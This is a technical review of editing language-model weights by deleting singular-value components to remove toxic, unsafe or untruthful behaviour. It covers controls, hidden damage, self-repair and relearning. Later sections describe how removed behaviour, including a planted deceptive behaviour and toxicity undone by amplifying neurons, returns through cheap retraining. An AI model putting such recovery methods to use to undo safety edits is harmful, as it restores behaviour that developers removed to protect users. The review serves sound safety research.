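| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProFS, GPT-2 medium (Uppaal and colleagues) | Toxicity | Differences between internal vectors for toxic and non-toxic text | 2 in each of 10 MLP output matrices | 48.0% → 26.8% | Perplexity 29.7 → 32.5 |
| EigenShift, LLaMA-2 7B (Shaik and colleagues) | Toxicity | Unembedding matrix | 5 in 1 matrix | 11.1% → 9.4%, probably not due to the edit | Perplexity 6.23 → 6.24 |
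| EigenShift, LLaMA-2 7B (Shaik and colleagues) | Toxicity | Unembedding matrix | 1,024 in 1 matrix | 11.1% → 4.7% | Perplexity 6.23 → 9.84 |
| Separate input and output directions, TinyLlama (Beniwal and Singh) | Toxicity | Nothing; uses average activations | 1 in each of 10 MLP output matrices | 44.6% → 29.8% (PolyGuard), 4.4% → 3.0% (LlamaGuard) | Perplexity 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Steer2Edit (Sun and colleagues) | Unsafe answers, untruthful answers, long reasoning | Nothing; uses average activations | At most 1 in each attention and MLP output matrix | 17.2%, 9.8% and 12.2% better than the best steering method | General performance matched to that of steering |

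## Damage to other abilities and return of the behaviour

An edit that lowers the rate of an unwanted behaviour may still damage other abilities, and the behaviour may return if someone trains the model further. Most of the toxicity experiments checked for damage with a perplexity score and a few standard tests, and none retrained the edited model to see whether the toxicity came back.

### Repeated edits and the dominant components

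Models break down after thousands of fact edits. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues linked this breakdown to the dominant components of the edited matrices. They worked mainly with the MLP matrices of Llama 3 8B and measured general ability on GLUE, a collection of language tests such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

They first rebuilt the matrices from only their largest components. The components whose singular values make up 5% of the total (summed without squaring) recovered about 62.6% of the model's performance. Some of that may come from correct guesses, since several GLUE tests have only two possible answers.

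Next they divided the components into ten groups, each with a tenth of that sum, and disturbed one group at a time. The disturbance was a random matrix connecting the group's input directions to all output directions, scaled to the same overall size for every group. Disturbing either of the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while disturbing any of the bottom three had little effect.

This comparison is unfair even though the disturbances are equal in size. The top groups contain fewer directions because their singular values are larger, so the same disturbance affects each direction more strongly. If one group has 10 input directions and another has 1,000, each direction in the smaller group is disturbed ten times as strongly. This concentration could explain part of the apparent fragility.

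The last experiment applied 2,000 fact edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. Performance remained stable for about ten rounds, then fell rapidly, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20, when the dominant directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones. But the dominant part of the matrix changed sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling, so the timing doesn't show that the rotation caused the collapse.

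The size of the edits may partly explain the rotation. In GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of one matrix from 106 to 20,947. Edits about 200 times as large as the original matrix supply the new dominant components, so the original components drop down the ranking even if the edits have hardly altered them.

### Protecting the dominant directions

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, REVIVE, filters each update before adding it to the weights. It finds the k largest components of the original matrix, enough to reach a chosen share of the sum of the singular values, and replaces the update ΔW with

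(I − UₖUₖᵀ) ΔW (I − VₖVₖᵀ),

where the columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are those components' output and input directions. This removes every part of the update that reads from or writes to a protected direction.

With the REVIVE filter, edited models kept 86% of their GLUE performance on average after 10,000 edits. With MEMIT alone, GLUE performance had fallen to nearly zero after 3,000. The filter also raised the share of successful edits on ZsRE after 10,000 edits from 0.08% to 83%.

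REVIVE protected neighbouring facts much less well than general ability. On CounterFact, the neighbourhood score was 89.7 for the unedited Llama 3, 48.1 after MEMIT alone and 62.2 after MEMIT with REVIVE. A model can therefore keep most of its general ability while many of its answers about related subjects change.

REVIVE's filter would reduce the deletion of W's dominant component to zero, because that deletion changes only the connection from v₁ to u₁, which the filter protects first. Deleting a component of the weight difference ΔW is less risky if that component's directions overlap little with the dominant directions of W. An editor can calculate this overlap before the edit.

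Llama 3's scores fell only after about 1,000 fact edits, so one small edit is unlikely to cause this kind of collapse. But deleting a dominant component can change the weights much more than inserting a fact does.

### When removing components helps

Removing the smallest components of a weight matrix can improve a model. Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER) in *The Truth Is in There* (2023). LASER keeps only the largest components of one matrix. They used a fifth of each dataset to choose the matrix and the number of components to keep, and the rest to measure accuracy.

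| Test | GPT-J, before → after | Llama 2 7B, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts (CounterFact) | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 50.2% → 56.2% | 59.3% → 64.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 70.9% → 97.5% | 75.5% → 88.4% |
| Reasoning about what people know | 37.1% → 38.3% | 44.8% → 63.4% |
| Questions with long answers (HotPotQA) | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |

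The gains came mostly from removing components of MLP matrices in later layers, and doing the same in early layers tended to do harm. Some of the best edits removed 99% of a matrix's components. Most of the facts that GPT-J recovered were rare in its training data.

Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components of the edited matrix to see what they contained. The model then answered with common words such as "the", or with a wrong answer of the right type. For example, the unedited model completed "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of" with "the". With only the large components it answered "Dutch", which is correct, and with only the small ones it answered "French". They suggest that the conflicting answers had averaged out to a meaningless word.

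This is evidence that deleting components can improve behaviour, but it doesn't support deleting a single dominant one, because the wrong answers came from many small components together. The evidence on side effects is limited. GPT-J's perplexity rose slightly, from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0, but each test had its own edit, so the table doesn't show how a model edited for one test performs on the others. The result also depends on restricting the edit to a suitable matrix. In compression experiments by Wang and colleagues, dropping small components throughout LLaMA-7B made the model useless.

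### Deleting the largest one per cent

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, compared both ends of the spectrum in the same models. Their "upper tail" is the 1% of components with the largest singular values. In the main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, they deleted two of the 128 components of each attention head's query and key matrices in layers 16 to 24. They chose these layers from the weights alone, before running any tests.

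The table gives average scores on five tests of mathematics, science, reading and general reasoning.

| Edit | Score | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.9 | 0 |
| Delete the largest 1% | 35.1 | 22.8 |
| Add a random matrix with the same singular values | 54.8 | 3.1 |
| Replace the largest 1% with such a random matrix | 50.9 | 7.0 |
| Disturb other directions, with matching activation size | 54.4 | 3.5 |
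| Delete the same number of the smallest components | 57.3 | 0.6 |

The small components contributed almost nothing to the scores on these tests. Even deleting the smaller half of the components left the score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, at 57.9%, compared with 57.8% before. This is compatible with the LASER result, because components that a model doesn't need can still interfere with its answers.

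However, deleting the smallest 1% of components is a weak control, because deleting the largest 1% removes hundreds of times more energy (the sum of the squared singular values). The smallest 1% hold at most 0.07% of the energy, while the largest 1% hold 31 to 41%, depending on the model.

Editing only layer 20, one of the nine layers, lowered the model's GSM8K score by 21.2 points. The losses from editing each layer separately add up to 99.5 points, more than the model's original score of 57.8. Shihab and colleagues take this lack of additivity as a sign of partial redundancy, but if the layers were redundant, single edits should cause small losses and editing all of them a large one. The layers seem more like steps in a sequence, where damage to one is enough to disrupt the ability. Editing a single layer can thus seriously damage an ability even if the edit is too narrow to remove a behaviour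 that several layers produce.

### What the random control has to match

Any large enough edit changes a model's behaviour, so if toxicity falls after a component is deleted, the cause may be the loss of that component or simply the size of the edit. The random control distinguishes between the two by making an edit of the same size in a random direction.

For a single component σuvᵀ, the control draws two random unit vectors p and q and computes

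W − σpqᵀ.

The subtracted matrix has the same rank, norm and singular value as the deleted component, but different directions. To match several components, Shihab and colleagues drew random sets of orthogonal directions, P and Q, and subtracted PΣQᵀ from W, where Σ contains the deleted singular values. They discarded any draw that overlapped too much with the deleted directions. In all 20 combinations of four models and five tests, deleting the real components did more damage than five random edits did on average, and 18 of the differences were statistically significant.

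This control matches the deletion's change to the weights but not its change to the layer's outputs. The mean squared change in the output is σ²vᵀCv for the deletion and σ²qᵀCq for the control, where C is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. If vᵀCv is 100 and C is about 1 in every other direction, the mean squared change is about 100 times as large for the deletion as for the control. A second control should therefore scale up the random edit until it changes the outputs as much as the deletion does, which in this case means multiplying it by ten.

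Shihab and colleagues addressed part of this problem with their activation-matched control. They scaled a disturbance outside the top directions until the average activation size and the variance of the attention scores matched those after the real deletion. This matches the state of the layer after the edit, but it does not ensure that the disturbance moved each output as far as the deletion did.

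One of the paper's controls is hard to explain. According to the formula, replacing the largest 1% deletes the same components as the main edit and then adds a random matrix. It should do about as much damage as the deletion, but the loss was 7.0 points, compared with 22.8 for the deletion. The matrix's smaller norm after deletion probably doesn't explain the difference, since scaling up the remaining components to restore the original norm did not help (31.9% on GSM8K, against 32.7% without scaling). Elsewhere, the paper reports an average loss of 19.5 points for what seems to be the same edit. The large components clearly matter in these experiments, but the size of their effect is less certain than it appears from the table.

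### An edit that must change nothing

A spectral edit involves loading a matrix, decomposing it, changing some singular values, multiplying the parts back together and saving the result. Each step can introduce an error, such as a transposed matrix, attention heads split in the wrong place or numbers rounded too coarsely.

An identity edit runs the whole procedure without changing any singular value. The rebuilt matrix and the model's outputs must match the originals within rounding error. Shihab and colleagues excluded every result whose identity edit failed this check.

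Without an identity edit, a change in behaviour could come from a programming error, and without random controls, it could come from damage that any edit of that size would cause. If either check is missing, the result doesn't show that the chosen component was responsible. The EigenShift experiment has this weakness because it had no random controls.

### Damage that perplexity misses

The main edit by Shihab and colleagues lowered the model's GSM8K score by 25.1 points but raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.10. The edited model had trouble keeping track of several quantities at once, which is seldom necessary for predicting the next word of an article. In 400 paired examples, the share of answers with a number attached to the wrong person or step rose from 12% to 33%.

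The edit also damaged abilities other than mathematics. The score on a test of keeping track of people and objects in long texts fell from 73.6% to 61.8%. Scores fell by 3.5 points on a test of following precise instructions and by 1.9 points on a test of common sense. Checking only perplexity and common sense would have made the edit look nearly harmless.

The edits to toxic behaviour changed other matrices, so they may not have caused the same kind of damage. But the main evidence of safety in several of those experiments was that perplexity rose only slightly, which can't rule out such damage.

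### Removing a direction and replacing heads

An experiment from August 2026 compared two ways to repair a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had been fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The first removed a direction, computed as the average difference between the internal vectors of the fine-tuned and original models on the same medical prompts. The second replaced the outputs of 17 attention heads with those of the same heads in the original model. A language model judged the answers to 36 held-out questions without being told which version had written each answer.

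| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 17 heads replaced | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The sample is small, so 18 unsafe answers out of 36 are compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 66%, and one out of 36 with a rate of up to about 14%. The gap between the two repairs is too large to be chance, but the experiment used only one set of questions and one training run per model. In a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing 14 units, each an attention head or a slice of an MLP layer, raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30.

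Removing a direction only takes something away, whereas replacing the heads requires running the original model on the same question and copying part of its processing into the fine-tuned model. The repaired model's answer therefore depends partly on the original model's processing. Replacing the heads also changes far more, since each of the 17 heads has 128 dimensions. For these reasons, the comparison does not show that the bad advice was located in those heads. The fine-tuning had changed MLP weights, and the search could have chosen slices of the MLP layers, but in Qwen it selected only attention heads.

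A further test shows why the written answers matter. With the direction added, the original model gave only two unsafe written answers out of 15, compared with one when a random direction of the same size was added. A multiple-choice score alone would have suggested that the direction had installed the bad behaviour, because the safe answer's lead fell from 25.1 to −0.2, compared with 19.9 for the random direction.

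General tests can also miss damage to neighbouring behaviours. In a related search for the attention heads behind a chat model's flattery, the model still passed a check on easy science questions when any one of the three highest-scoring heads was switched off. But its agreeableness score fell from 99% to 51%, 57% or 82%, depending on the head.

### Behaviour that training only bypasses

A behaviour can disappear from a model's output while the weights that produce it stay in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this for preference training with DPO in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. To find MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium whose output vectors promote toxic words, they compared each neuron's vector with a direction trained to separate toxic comments from others.

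DPO reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the output vectors of the toxic neurons hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. Many small changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream so that it activated these neurons less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, with no increase in perplexity.

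In Llama 2, DPO also left the toxic vectors in place but mostly switched them off through the layer's gates, which control how much each neuron contributes. Reopening eight gates raised the toxicity score from 0.138 to 0.217, well below the original 0.359. The bypass therefore explains the return of toxicity more fully in GPT-2 than in Llama 2.

Deleting the component σuvᵀ has an advantage here because the matrix then maps v to zero, so amplifying the input along v can't restore the output. But this applies only to the deleted component. Lee and colleagues worked with 128 toxic vectors from many layers, and a deletion in one matrix leaves most of such a set unchanged. Amplifying the remaining toxic neurons after a deletion would take little compute and would test whether the behaviour is really gone.

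### Compensation by the rest of the network

Other layers can also compensate for an edit without any further training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated. It also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. If an edit weakens that token and these layers then lower its score less, they cancel part of the edit's effect.

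Some compensation comes from the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before each layer. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), where the second entry promotes the unwanted behaviour. Dividing by the length gives (0.60, 0.80). An edit that halves the second entry gives (3, 2), or (0.83, 0.55) after normalisation. The second entry has fallen by 31% instead of 50%, and the first has grown, although the edit did not change it.

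*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimated that normalisation made up for around 30% of a disabled attention head's direct effect on the output, on average. The estimate covers only the 2% of tokens on which a head has the largest effect, and the percentage varied widely between tokens. The paper also limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, which could distort the average.

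These experiments disabled whole heads or layers, so the figures may not carry over to single components. The experiments do show that an editor can't calculate the final effect of a deletion from the edited matrix alone and has to measure it at the model's output.

### How quickly retraining restores a behaviour

A deleted component would probably come back quickly if someone trained the model on examples of the behaviour. The deletion removes only the connection between v and u, so earlier layers still produce inputs along v and later layers still respond to u. During training, each token's gradient is again an outer product δxᵀ, where x contains v and δ probably still points largely along u. Training would then rebuild almost exactly the component that the editor removed.

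*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a theorem that supports this for dominant directions. It assumes that the model changes approximately linearly during retraining and that the retraining data resemble the removed data. The gap that the edit left along direction k then shrinks in proportion to e^(−cσₖ²T) after T steps, where c is a constant. Recovering 90% takes

T = ln(10)/(cσₖ²)

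steps. If cσₖ² is 0.5, that is about five steps. For a direction with a tenth of that σ, it is about 460. Here σ measures how much the internal vectors vary along a direction, not a singular value of the weights, so the theorem applies to a deleted component only if its output direction is also one along which these vectors vary strongly.

Experiments with other removal methods also show that removed behaviour or knowledge can return. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a memorised secret out of a small test model, then trained the model on the secret. The secret returned after one training step when the edit was in a value matrix and after three when it was in an MLP layer, compared with two for the unedited model. A classifier could still detect the secret's trace perfectly in the edited model's internal vectors.

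In some cases, larger models needed more retraining before the behaviour returned. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) used further training to remove a deceptive behaviour. After retraining on ten examples of the behaviour, the model showed it on 2.2% and 3.3% of test items in two runs. After 25 examples, the rate was 88.3%, so stopping the test at ten would have made the removal look lasting.

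How much of the behaviour returns also depends on the retraining data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retraining is effective with access to the removed examples, while indirect substitutes restore far less. But in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), training on Wikipedia text was enough to restore the original scores for the older methods of removing hazardous biology knowledge, and none of the tested methods withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning.

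In that study, applying the removal again after fine-tuning recovered part of its effect. Repeating component deletion should do the same and takes little computation, although the restored component may have a slightly different direction. Repeating the removal helps a developer who keeps control of the weights, but it offers no protection once others can download and retrain the model.

### A test in order

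The following sequence would show whether an edit removes one behaviour, leaves others alone and lasts.

1. Choose the matrix, the component and the strength on one set of prompts, then fix all three. Searching over many components and reporting the best result on the same prompts would overstate the effect, because some component will look good by chance.
2. Run an identity edit, then measure the behaviour on new prompts, including different wordings and topics. Judge the written answers, without telling the judge which model produced them. Telling a rate of 5% from one of 10% reliably takes about 430 prompts per model, so 36 are enough only for very large effects.
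3. Repeat the measurement with random edits of the same rank and singular value, and with random edits that change the layer's outputs by the same amount. If the real deletion reduces the behaviour more than all of 19 random edits, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20. With only five random edits it is 1 in 6.
4. Test neighbouring behaviours. For insults, these include recognising an insult, quoting one in a news report and criticising someone harshly but politely. Include prompts on which the input has a large negative amount of v, because the deletion also removes that end of the direction.
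5. Run general benchmarks before and after the edit. They should include mathematics with several steps, long texts with many people to keep track of, and precise instructions, as well as perplexity. If the model fails here or in the previous step, the signs listed with the assumptions behind a single deletion can help to find out why.
6. Retrain the edited model and measure the behaviour at several points. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) offers a suitable fixed budget: five passes through 50 documents, with the same settings for every model. Use examples of the behaviour in one run and harmless text in another. Give the same training to a model that never had the behaviour, such as the version from before fine-tuning in an experiment with a planted behaviour. If the edited model picks the behaviour up much faster than that one, the deletion left most of the mechanism in place.
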